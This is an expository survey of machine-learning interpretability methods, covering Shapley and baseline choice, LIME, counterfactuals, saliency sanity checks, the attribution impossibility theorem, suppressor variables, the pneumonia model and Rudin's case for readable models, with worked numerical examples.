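Exact Shapley values can also mislead about which feature matters. For the product x₁x₂ at (0, 5) with baseline (1, 1), x₁ = 0 makes the output 0 whatever x₂ is. Yet the Shapley values are (−3, 2), so x₂ gets a substantial score for a prediction it could not have changed. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* reports that SHAP scores mislead about relative influence for some models, and proposes a new definition based on sets of feature values that determine the prediction. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) reports that the defect is not limited to unusual classifiers.

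### The choice of baseline

With baseline (1, 1), the product starts at 1. Switching x₁ first raises the output by 1, and switching it second raises it by 3, so its Shapley value is 2. For x₂ the two rises are 2 and 4, with an average of 3. Moving the baseline has turned a tie into a lead for x₂, and another baseline puts x₁ ahead:

| Method | Baseline | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | none | 3 | 2 | not meaningful |
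| Gradient times input | none | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Occlusion | (0, 0) | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients, Shapley | (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients, Shapley | (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients, Shapley | (1, 2) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

The last three rows divide up different rises, from 0, from 1 and from 2. An attribution of this kind is relative to a baseline, so one can't interpret it without knowing that baseline.

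For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest using a black image as the baseline, and more generally a baseline where the output is close to zero. A feature with the same value in the input and the baseline always gets 0, so black pixels get no credit with a black baseline, even if the model is recognising a black cat. For a patient, the baseline could be, for example, an average patient, a healthy one or the same patient last year. The physician is better placed than the software to choose among these.

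### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to the complicated one near the input being explained. It makes random changes to the input, runs the complicated model on each changed version, and fits a linear function to the outputs, usually with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. The coefficients are the explanation. For images, the features are patches that LIME can switch on or off.

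Near (2, 3), the product for the changed input (2 + e₁, 3 + e₂) is

6 + 3e₁ + 2e₂ + e₁e₂

If the random changes are independent and centred on zero, the last term has no linear trend, and the fit without a penalty recovers the slopes (3, 2). The fit is good only near the original input. At (4, 5), for example, the linear function gives 16, while the product is 20.

LIME's result depends on the size of the region, much as other methods' results depend on the baseline. In the flat example at x = 2, small changes stay on the flat part, so LIME returns 0, as the gradient does. Larger changes reach the sloping part below x = 1 and make the coefficient positive.

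### Counterfactual explanations

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan when x₁·x₂ reaches 7. An applicant at (2, 3) may care less about dividing up the 6 than about what would have to change. A counterfactual explanation answers this with the smallest change v that alters the decision:

minimise ‖v‖ subject to decision(x + v) ≠ decision(x)

Here the nearest approved input is about (2.22, 3.15), at a distance of 0.27. Raising x₁ alone by 0.33 or x₂ alone by 0.5 would also lead to approval. Measuring x₂ on another scale changes which approved input is nearest.

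A counterfactual explanation uses no axioms or baseline. One query is enough to check that the counterfactual input gets a different decision, but not that it is the closest such input. Practical software uses search heuristics that find a nearby counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the nearest.

*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) combines attribution with counterfactuals by dividing the change in output between an input and its counterfactual among the features, using only inputs from the box between the two. In the loan example, ordinary Shapley values with (2, 3) as the baseline attribute about 0.67 of the rise from 6 to 7 to x₁ and 0.33 to x₂.

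### Do attributions depend on what the model has learned?

An attribution for an image classifier is usually drawn as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels with high scores. An edge detector can outline the bird in a photograph without using a trained model, so a saliency map that outlines the bird can look convincing without explaining the model's prediction.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests. First, they replaced a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map stays the same in these comparisons, it can't be showing what the model learned.

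Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a method that uses slopes with respect to activations late in the network, changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation maps barely changed when random weights replaced the trained ones, however many layers were replaced. In a network trained on handwritten digits with shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation map still marked most of the digit as positive evidence.

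With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when the ranking included signs, its correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost at once. Both methods multiply by the input, so the picture remains visible in their output.

Sundararajan and Taly had already defended integrated gradients in *A Note about* (2018), a reply to an earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). They argued that the method seemed insensitive to parameter values because the workshop paper had ignored the signs of the scores and included black pixels, which always score 0 with a black baseline. Almost 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and two lists of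 random positive numbers with that many zeros in the same positions have a high rank correlation. Without the black pixels, randomizing the output layer alone lowered the correlation between the original and new absolute scores to about 0.4, roughly what random scores multiplied by the same image would give. Sundararajan and Taly added that they had not shown the method to be trustworthy.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later questioned the test itself, finding that the result depends on the task. It used images containing several objects and trained different models to classify different objects. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the object each model was trained to classify, and so passed the test.

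Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that a map of pure noise gets an excellent score, because it never resembles the previous map. They also argue that a correct map should partly survive when only the upper layers are randomized. If a patch of lake has no effect on the lower layers' output, it can't affect the upper layers either, so it should score low both before and after they are randomized. In their occlusion tests, which measure whether covering high-scoring regions changes the prediction, guided backpropagation and LRP did better than plain gradients and integrated gradients. Several of these researchers helped to develop LRP, though the argument about noise doesn't depend on that.

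The test is therefore more useful for rejecting a map than for choosing one. If a map for a given task stays the same when the model's weights are fully randomized, it can't help debug that model. If the map changes, it may be faithful or noise. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test in this limited way, as one diagnostic among several.

### How often the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use attributions at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. They minded when the methods differed on the top features, their order or their signs, but not when only the attribution values differed.

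Krishna and colleagues used these complaints to define six measures of agreement between methods. One is the share of the top k features that two methods have in common. A stricter one counts only features with the same rank in both lists, and the strictest also requires the same sign. They compared LIME, a sampling version of SHAP, and four gradient methods on data about defendants, loans, news articles and photographs.

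For a neural network trained on seven features of defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings of the features for several defendants. Disagreement was worse on the loan data, which has 20 features, and worse still on news articles, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. For photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored the same large patches. When the features were single pixels, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

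On the two tabular datasets, gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. This is to be expected from the definitions alone, since the first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions. Even for a linear function, the two can give different rankings that are both correct. At the input (1, 10), the function 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 has slopes (3, −2), which put x₁ first, and contributions relative to zero of (3, −20), which put x₂ first.

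So the methods disagree partly because they answer different questions. This still leaves users with a practical problem, because they often don't know which question they are asking. In a follow-up survey by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of the responses showed that people either settled disagreements by arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to settle them.

Newer studies also find that explanation methods disagree. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) used SHAP and LIME to explain 100 credit-risk predictions. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but ordered them differently, and the feature LIME ranked first was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. For language models, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) used LIME and integrated gradients to rank the same candidate explanations for 10,880 examples. The two methods ranked the same candidate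 first only about a fifth of the time. Retraining a model can also change the rankings. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) found unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

Agreement between the methods suggests that interactions between inputs play little part in the prediction. Laberge (2024) puts all the methods in one mathematical framework and shows that, where they agree, they match the explanation of an additive model, which is a sum of separate effects.

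In *Position*, Karimi (2026) attributes the disputes to the lack of a causal model of the system. This is persuasive for an applicant who wants to know what to do, since raising one's income may change other features too. It is less persuasive for disputes about the model itself, because the table above has five different pairs of scores for the product even though the product is fully known. A causal question such as "what happens to the output if x₁ becomes 0?" has a single answer only because the person asking has already chosen the comparison.

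### The impossibility theorem

An attribution reduces a whole function to one number per feature, much as an average reduces a dataset to one number. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) develops this comparison and calls explanations "statistics of functions". Very different functions can have the same attributions, just as very different datasets can have the same average. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) shows how serious this problem is for attributions.

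Suppose two models each take one feature, x, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. Model A computes x/2. Model B rises as 2x until x = 1 and then falls as 3 − x. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both. But at x = 2, raising x increases A's output and decreases B's. Changing model A only far from the input, so that it outputs −5 at 0, raises its attribution to 6 even though its outputs near x = 2 stay the same.

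The general theorem has four premises:

1. The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients qualify.
2. The user wants to know how the output responds when a feature moves within some fixed distance of its current value.
3. The baseline includes values beyond that distance.
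4. The possible models include some that behave near the input in either of the ways the user wants to tell apart, and are made of linear pieces elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks are flexible enough.

Suppose the user wants to know whether the output rises or falls. Any rule that decides this from the attribution alone then satisfies

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where the two terms are the rule's guaranteed success rates on rising and on falling models. Tossing a coin achieves 1. A positive score therefore doesn't guarantee that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of 0 doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials which took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. The theorem rules out that inference unless the analyst knows more about the model.

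This is a statement about the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained networks. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used each method to infer whether a feature should go up or down to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They found the right answers by moving the feature within 10% of its range and querying the model. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as accurate as guessing.

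Several tasks escape the theorem. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour. If the question concerns a small enough change, the gradient answers it correctly. And the user can always skip attribution and query the model directly. If the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature, n random queries within a distance δ detect a change of size ε with probability

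1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries are enough for 92%. When features move together, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries for ten features.

The theorem also does not apply to the task completeness was designed for, accounting for the difference between an output and a baseline output. An insurer who has to itemise the difference between a customer's premium and the standard one can use Shapley values, but the customer would be wrong to treat the items as advice on how to lower the premium.

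*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) suggests another solution: scoring groups of features. It proves that when features are correlated, one score per feature can't represent even some very simple functions, while scores for groups can. For the product, this would mean giving the 6 to the pair without splitting it.

### When an explanation adds to the prediction

Günther and colleagues, in a paper revised in November 2026, ask whether the user can learn anything about the model's other predictions from the explanation. They start with all the functions that the user considers possible, then rule out those whose output at the explained input x differs from the model's prediction. The explanation is informative if it further restricts the outputs that the remaining functions can produce on a random sample of inputs.

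Their results depend on how complicated the model might be. The decision trees in the table below are models that sort inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree's depth is the number of questions in its longest series.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | a function whose slopes are limited and change at a limited rate |
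| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a decision tree of limited depth |
| Some counterfactual | a tree of any depth or any continuous function | a decision tree of limited depth |
| The nearest counterfactual | none of the classes studied | a tree of any depth or any continuous function |

The first row is consistent with Bilodeau and colleagues' finding that gradients are reliable for small enough changes. If slopes can change arbitrarily fast, "small enough" may be so small that no other data point falls within the range. The last two rows differ because the nearest counterfactual establishes the model's decision across a whole region, while a counterfactual from a heuristic search gives the decision at only one point. In the loan example, the nearest counterfactual guarantees that the model rejects everyone within 0.27 of the applicant.

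SHAP is uninformative even for additive models whose parts are trees of unlimited depth, although it recovers each feature's contribution to these models exactly. When a tree can be arbitrarily deep, the contribution of an income of 30,000 does not restrict the contribution of an income of 30,001.

Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them. This matters because analysts often average absolute SHAP values over a dataset and, as *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) notes, discard features with small averages. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that many explanations might support a conclusion with high probability, which their all-or-nothing definition can't capture.

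They still consider explanations useful for debugging or exploring data, where a hint that is sometimes wrong can save time. For a contested medical or legal decision, they recommend supplying information about the model's complexity along with the explanation. For the product function, such information could be that the slopes change by at most one unit per unit of distance. Someone who knows this limit, as well as the output 6 and the slopes (3, 2) at the point (2, 3), can predict the output anywhere within 0.1 of that point with an error of at most 0.005.

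## Reading the parameters of linear models, additive models and decision trees

Attributions and response curves describe how a model's output changes with its inputs. For a linear model, an additive model or a small decision tree, an expert can instead read the learned mapping directly from the stored numbers, which describe the model exactly. The correlations between features mostly determine whether these numbers also describe the patients or defendants in the data.

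### Coefficients of a linear model

A linear model computes

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The coefficient w₁ is the change in the output when x₁ rises by one unit and all the other features stay the same. In logistic regression, which predicts probabilities, the weighted sum of the features is in log-odds, so a coefficient of 1 means that raising the feature by one unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

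The size of a coefficient depends on the unit of its feature. A model that adds 0.01 to a health score for each gram of fruit a person eats per day adds 10 for each kilogram, and its predictions are the same either way. To compare coefficients, analysts often multiply each one by the standard deviation of its feature. If fruit consumption has a standard deviation of 200 grams, the result is 2 in both units. This comparison holds for one population only, because the same coefficient would rank lower among people who all eat similar amounts of fruit.

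The condition that other features stay the same is easy to forget. *Scope of Interpretability*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a model that predicts a house's value from its size and number of rooms. The coefficient for rooms may be negative, although houses with more rooms usually cost more, because it applies to houses of equal size, where more rooms means smaller rooms.

In the extreme case, two features are duplicates, so x₁ = x₂ in every record. The models 3x₁ and 103x₁ − 100x₂ then make the same predictions on these records, as does any other model whose two coefficients add up to 3. Someone who reads the second model could conclude that x₂ strongly lowers the output, but the data don't support this. The two models differ only when x₁ and x₂ differ, which never happened in training. For example, if x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 1.1, the first model outputs 3 and the second outputs −7.

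When two features are identical, a linear model's predictions depend only on the sum of their coefficients. Training procedures often narrow the choice of coefficients by penalizing large ones. If the sum is 3, a penalty on the squares gives each feature a coefficient of 1.5. A penalty on the absolute values rules out 103 and −100, but is the same for 3 and 0 as for 1 and 2. In both cases, the data don't determine how the sum is split between the features. Features that are strongly correlated but not identical cause a milder form of the same problem.

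### Shape functions of an additive model

A generalised additive model replaces the straight line for each feature with a curve. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), an overview of the field, gives the general form, which in slightly different notation is

g(prediction) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each f is a shape function, which training fits as a smooth curve or a series of steps. The link function g puts the prediction on a scale where the effects add up, such as log-odds for a probability. If g is the logarithm, for example, the product of two positive features becomes additive, because log(x₁x₂) = log x₁ + log x₂.

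An expert reads a shape function by comparing its height at two values of the feature. The difference is the change in g(prediction) when the feature moves from the first value to the second and all other features stay fixed. The model has no interactions on this scale, so the change is the same for every case. A partial dependence curve on this scale has the same shape, so reading the parameters and varying the inputs show the same effect of the feature.

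Adding 5 to the curve f₁ and subtracting 5 from f₂ changes no prediction, so the height of a single curve is meaningful only under a convention. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) shifts each curve so that its average over the training data is zero. A positive value then means that the feature raises the patient's risk above the baseline.

Correlated features cause an ambiguity that no such convention removes. If x₂ = x₁² throughout the data, a model can use a parabola for x₁ and a flat line for x₂, or a flat line for x₁ and a straight line for x₂, and make the same predictions either way. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes several kinds of non-identifiability like this and urges restraint in calling such models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses.

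Caruana and colleagues also add terms for selected pairs of features and display each term as a heat map. They call the resulting model a GA²M. The pair terms let the model learn interactions, but to see the effect of one feature, readers must combine its curve with every heat map that includes it.

### Splits and leaves of a decision tree

A decision tree can be read from its splits, each of which compares a feature with a cut-off, and from the predictions stored in its leaves. The path from the top of the tree to a leaf fully describes how the model reached a prediction. The choice of units doesn't affect this reading, because converting a feature from grams to kilograms rescales its cut-offs and leaves the rest of the tree unchanged.

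A split applies only to the cases that reach it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives a short example that an algorithm called CORELS learned from the Broward County data on defendants. It is a rule list, a tree in which every "yes" leads straight to a prediction:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
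2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Sex appears only in the first rule, but its effect also depends on the third. A woman of 19 with five prior offences gets the same prediction as a man of 19. So sex changes the prediction only for people aged 18 to 20 with at most three prior offences.

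A tree can only represent a gradual change as a series of jumps, and the algorithm places the cut-offs wherever they improve the fit, so the list does not show that risk drops on a person's 24th birthday. A feature can also be missing from the tree and still be relevant, because a tree that splits on one of two duplicate features gains nothing from splitting on the other.

The structure also depends on how the algorithm searches. Most tree algorithms are greedy, which means that they choose each split for its immediate benefit. Suppose the correct output is x₁·x₂ and each feature is +1 or −1 at random. Splitting on x₁ leaves an average output of 0 on both sides, so a greedy algorithm finds no benefit and may stop, although a tree with four leaves would be perfect. According to Rudin, greedy methods might use 200 conditions where 5 would be as accurate. CORELS instead searches for the rule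 list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, the list gets an extra rule only if that rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The search is hard in general, but CORELS found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

### A large weight on a feature that contains no signal

Even in a linear model with a unique best solution, an expert can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct coefficient. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, demonstrate this with two measurement channels. One records a brain signal s plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat. The other records only the disturbance:

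x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly because subtracting x₂ cancels the disturbance in x₁. Its weights, 1 and −1, are equal in size, even though x₂ contains none of the signal. A surgeon who assumed that large weights show where a brain function is located could therefore cut in the wrong place.

The uninformative channel can have the larger weight. In another example by Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ in the average of x₁ but not of x₂, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives x₂ twice the weight of x₁. The correlation with the class is 0.83 for x₁ alone, 0.04 for x₂ alone and 0.92 for the weighted sum.

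Haufe and colleagues distinguish between a filter, which extracts the signal from the measurements, and a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. The weights are a filter, while the surgeon needs the pattern. For a linear model with one output,

pattern = (covariance matrix of the features × weights) / (variance of the output)

Suppose s and d are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Then x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. Multiplying the covariance matrix by the weights gives

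- for x₁: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1
- for x₂: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

The output is s, which has variance 1, so the division changes nothing. The pattern is (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in x₁ alone.

Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, where they knew the true pattern. The weights of an ordinary logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with that pattern. Penalties on the weights raised the correlation to between 0.65 and 0.76, and converting the weights to patterns raised it to between 0.96 and 0.99. One of the penalties favours sparse models, in which most weights are zero, but sparsity doesn't solve the problem because a model may need an uninformative channel to be accurate.

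If the features are uncorrelated, each entry of the pattern is the weight multiplied by a variance, so the weights and the pattern have the same signs and zeros. An expert can then tell from the weights which features carry the signal. Haufe and colleagues say that the features in real brain recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated.

The pattern, however, doesn't describe how the model responds to a change in a feature. Raising x₂ by one while x₁ stays the same lowers the output by one, as the weight −1 indicates, but the pattern's entry for x₂ is 0. Each entry equals the covariance between a feature and the output, divided by the output's variance, so one can calculate the pattern from inputs and outputs alone. For the duplicated features above, the models 3x₁ and 103x₁ − 100x₂ have the same pattern, although their weights are very different. In the terms of Freiesleben and colleagues, weights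 are suited to an audit of the model and patterns to scientific inference about the data.

Brain researchers now call the conversion the Haufe transformation. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity. The paper interprets only the size of each entry because arbitrary choices, such as how the classes are labelled, can affect the sign.

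### Suppressor variables

Statisticians call x₂ in this example a suppressor variable, a feature that has no statistical association with the target but improves predictions by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) give the medical example of a blood marker that indicates a disease. The marker's normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. An accurate model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A clinician who sees the weight on sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease.

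Methods that probe a model's responses have the same problem. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the results of a range of methods for the best possible classifier in a problem with two features, one of them a suppressor. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP, permutation importance and partial dependence all assign importance to the suppressor, and the nearest counterfactual changes its value. The pattern gives the suppressor zero importance, as does averaging the model's output over real cases with similar values of the feature.

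For the model x₁ − x₂, the partial dependence on x₂ is a line with slope −1, and shuffling x₂ raises the mean squared error from 0 to 2. The average output over real cases with a given x₂ is zero, because the output is s, which is unrelated to d. *Greedy Function Approximation* rejected this kind of average because it mixes the effects of different features. That objection is right if the aim is to describe the function, but here the mixing reveals that x₂ is unrelated to the target.

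Wilming and colleagues propose that a method should mark a feature as important only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. This rule is reasonable for someone looking for causes of a disease, but it has two drawbacks. First, it excludes x₂, which improves accuracy. The best linear model that uses x₁ alone has a mean squared error of 0.5, and adding x₂ reduces it to 0, so a hospital that stopped measuring x₂ would get worse predictions. Second, the rule can exclude features that matter only through interactions. If the target is x₁·x₂ and each feature is +1 or −1 at random, neither feature alone is associated with the target, so both would count as unimportant even though together they determine it completely. In their 2023 paper, Wilming and colleagues leave interactions to future work.

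*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) accepts that different users need different information. A developer who wants to remove unused features only needs to know which ones the model uses. A regulator who finds a non-zero weight on sex in a hiring model needs to know whether the model treats sex as evidence about job performance or uses it to remove the influence of sex from another feature, which the weight alone can't show.

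*Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) shows that additive models have the same problem as linear ones, because their shape functions also give importance to suppressors. The paper extends the pattern to additive models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) develops a similar correction for explaining single predictions of other non-linear models.

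### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a project in the United States trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a simpler system learned readable rules from the same kind of data, including the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

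The rule was true of the data because, as Caruana and colleagues explain, hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died than in the general population. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Without this care, their risk would have been much higher than average, so a hospital that used the prediction to send them home would have endangered them.

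The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same association. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthma patients, but rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what similar faults remained. They chose logistic regression instead, whose asthma coefficient they could correct by hand.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with a GA²M that had 46 single-feature terms and 10 pair terms, using data on 14,199 patients. It too predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. An expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns that researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains these patterns too.

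The curve for heart rate also revealed a quirk in the records. Predicted risk was high for very slow and very fast heart rates, but the curve barely changed between 40 and 120 beats per minute. No patient had a recorded rate in this range. The data had a 0 for the 91% of patients whose heart rate was either normal or not measured.

Asthma was associated with survival, so it is not a suppressor variable in this model, and converting weights to patterns would not have removed it. The prediction was accurate for patients who received the usual care, but it would have been a mistake to use it to decide whether to give that care. Reading the parameters drew attention to the association but could not explain it, which took knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma. Caruana and colleagues warn against causal readings, and note that adding or removing features and retraining would change some of the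 other curves.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues from cases like this that organisations should use models people can read for high-stakes decisions, instead of using black boxes and explaining them afterwards. A black box is a model that is too complicated to understand or that its owner keeps secret.

One premise of Rudin's argument is that explanations of black boxes are unfaithful. The explanations Rudin means are simpler models that imitate the black box. An imitation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, but one that matches 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. It may also use different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool for assessing defendants, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may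 not use race at all, and that its scores could still differ by race because age and criminal history are correlated with it. The premise is strong against imitation models but weaker against other kinds of explanation, because a gradient or a correctly computed counterfactual is true of the black box, though incomplete.

Rudin next argues that explanations can be incomplete. A saliency map shows where in an image a network finds its evidence but not how it uses this evidence, and the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph can look almost identical. Rudin concedes that explanations are somewhat useful for finding faults. One X-ray model relied on the word "portable", which appeared in images from a particular type of machine, and Rudin thinks that even a black box with an explanation would have revealed this.

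Two further premises concern how people use the models. A judge often has information that the model lacks, but can't combine it sensibly with a score without knowing what went into the score. COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Complicated models also make data-entry mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and with a 1% error rate for each, about 73% of questionnaires would contain at least one error. This is an objection to long questionnaires more than to black boxes, since a readable model with 130 inputs would have the same problem.

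The most disputed premise is that readable models need not be less accurate. Rudin limits this mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as medical or criminal records, and says she has not yet met a high-stakes problem that required a black box. The rule list above is about as accurate as COMPAS. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results led to corrections in the data that improved accuracy much more. Her case is also stronger because many different models can be equally accurate on the same data, and one of them may be simple.

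Caruana and colleagues provide a direct comparison. Their measure is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who did not:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pair terms (GA²M) | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
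| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The GA²M matches or beats both black boxes in the table. But the 1990s neural networks, which are not in the table, had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data, slightly more than the GA²M does. On another pneumonia dataset, they had beaten it by much more, 0.86 to 0.77. The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, so nobody can take it in as a whole, and Caruana and colleagues show only the six terms that add most to the risk of each of three patients. A model with fewer terms would be easier to read but might be less accurate.

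Recent work still treats accuracy and interpretability as a trade-off. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports that additive models fit poorly when features interact, and that pair terms improve accuracy but make the model harder to interpret. It proposes a model that allows several shape functions per feature, intended to be nearly as readable as a plain additive model and nearly as accurate as a GA²M. How much accuracy an additive model loses depends on the problem. If the target is x₁·x₂ and each feature is +1 or −1 at random, the best additive model predicts 0 for every input, while adding a single pair term makes the predictions perfect. For images, Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages, and proposes building some interpretability into the networks, for example by having them compare each input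 with prototypes.

Haufe and colleagues (2024) call the supposed trade-off misleading for a different reason. They argue that simple models are not automatically interpretable, because suppressor variables make linear and additive models as easy to misread as attributions. This conflicts with Rudin's view less than it seems to, because Rudin wants people to understand how a model reaches its predictions and says explicitly that this differs from understanding how the world works. A defendant can check a rule list line by line without knowing whether any of its features cause crime, but a doctor who wants to learn about a disease from a model's coefficients needs the knowledge of the data that Haufe and colleagues call for.

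Rudin also admits that readable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that companies earn money from secret models. She therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker alternative would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task, which would at least show any difference in accuracy.

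## Reading the weights of neural networks

A linear model has one coefficient per feature, so an expert can tell which feature each coefficient multiplies. In a neural network, only the first layer's weights multiply features. Deeper weights multiply the activations of unnamed units, and very different sets of weights can produce the same mapping. Researchers have still read parts of some networks, though mostly by using the activations as well as the weights.

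### Why a single weight means little

Take a network with two hidden units that outputs the larger of two non-negative numbers:

a₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

a₂ = ReLU(x₂)

output = a₁ + a₂

For the input (5, 2), the activations are 3 and 2, so the output is 5. For (2, 5), they are 0 and 5, and the output is again 5.

The weight from x₂ to a₁ is −1, but raising x₂ never lowers the network's output, as it would if the weight were a coefficient in a linear model. While x₁ is larger than x₂, the −1 in a₁ cancels the +1 in a₂. Once x₂ is larger, a₁ is 0 and the weight has no effect.

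The position and size of a weight are also partly arbitrary. These three networks compute the same mapping:

| Network | Unit 1: weights in | Unit 1: weight out | Unit 2: weights in | Unit 2: weight out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, −1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Reordered | (0, 1) | 1 | (1, −1) | 1 |
| Rescaled | (10, −10) | 0.1 | (0, 1) | 1 |

The reordered network stores the two units in the opposite order. In the rescaled network, the weights into unit 1 are ten times as large and the weight out of it is one tenth as large, which leaves the output unchanged because ReLU(10u) = 10·ReLU(u). The weight from x₁ to unit 1 is therefore 1 in the original network, 0 in the reordered one and 10 in the rescaled one, although all three compute the same function.

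Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*, define such a symmetry as a change ρ to the parameters that leaves the output the same for every input:

f(x; ρ(θ)) = f(x; θ)

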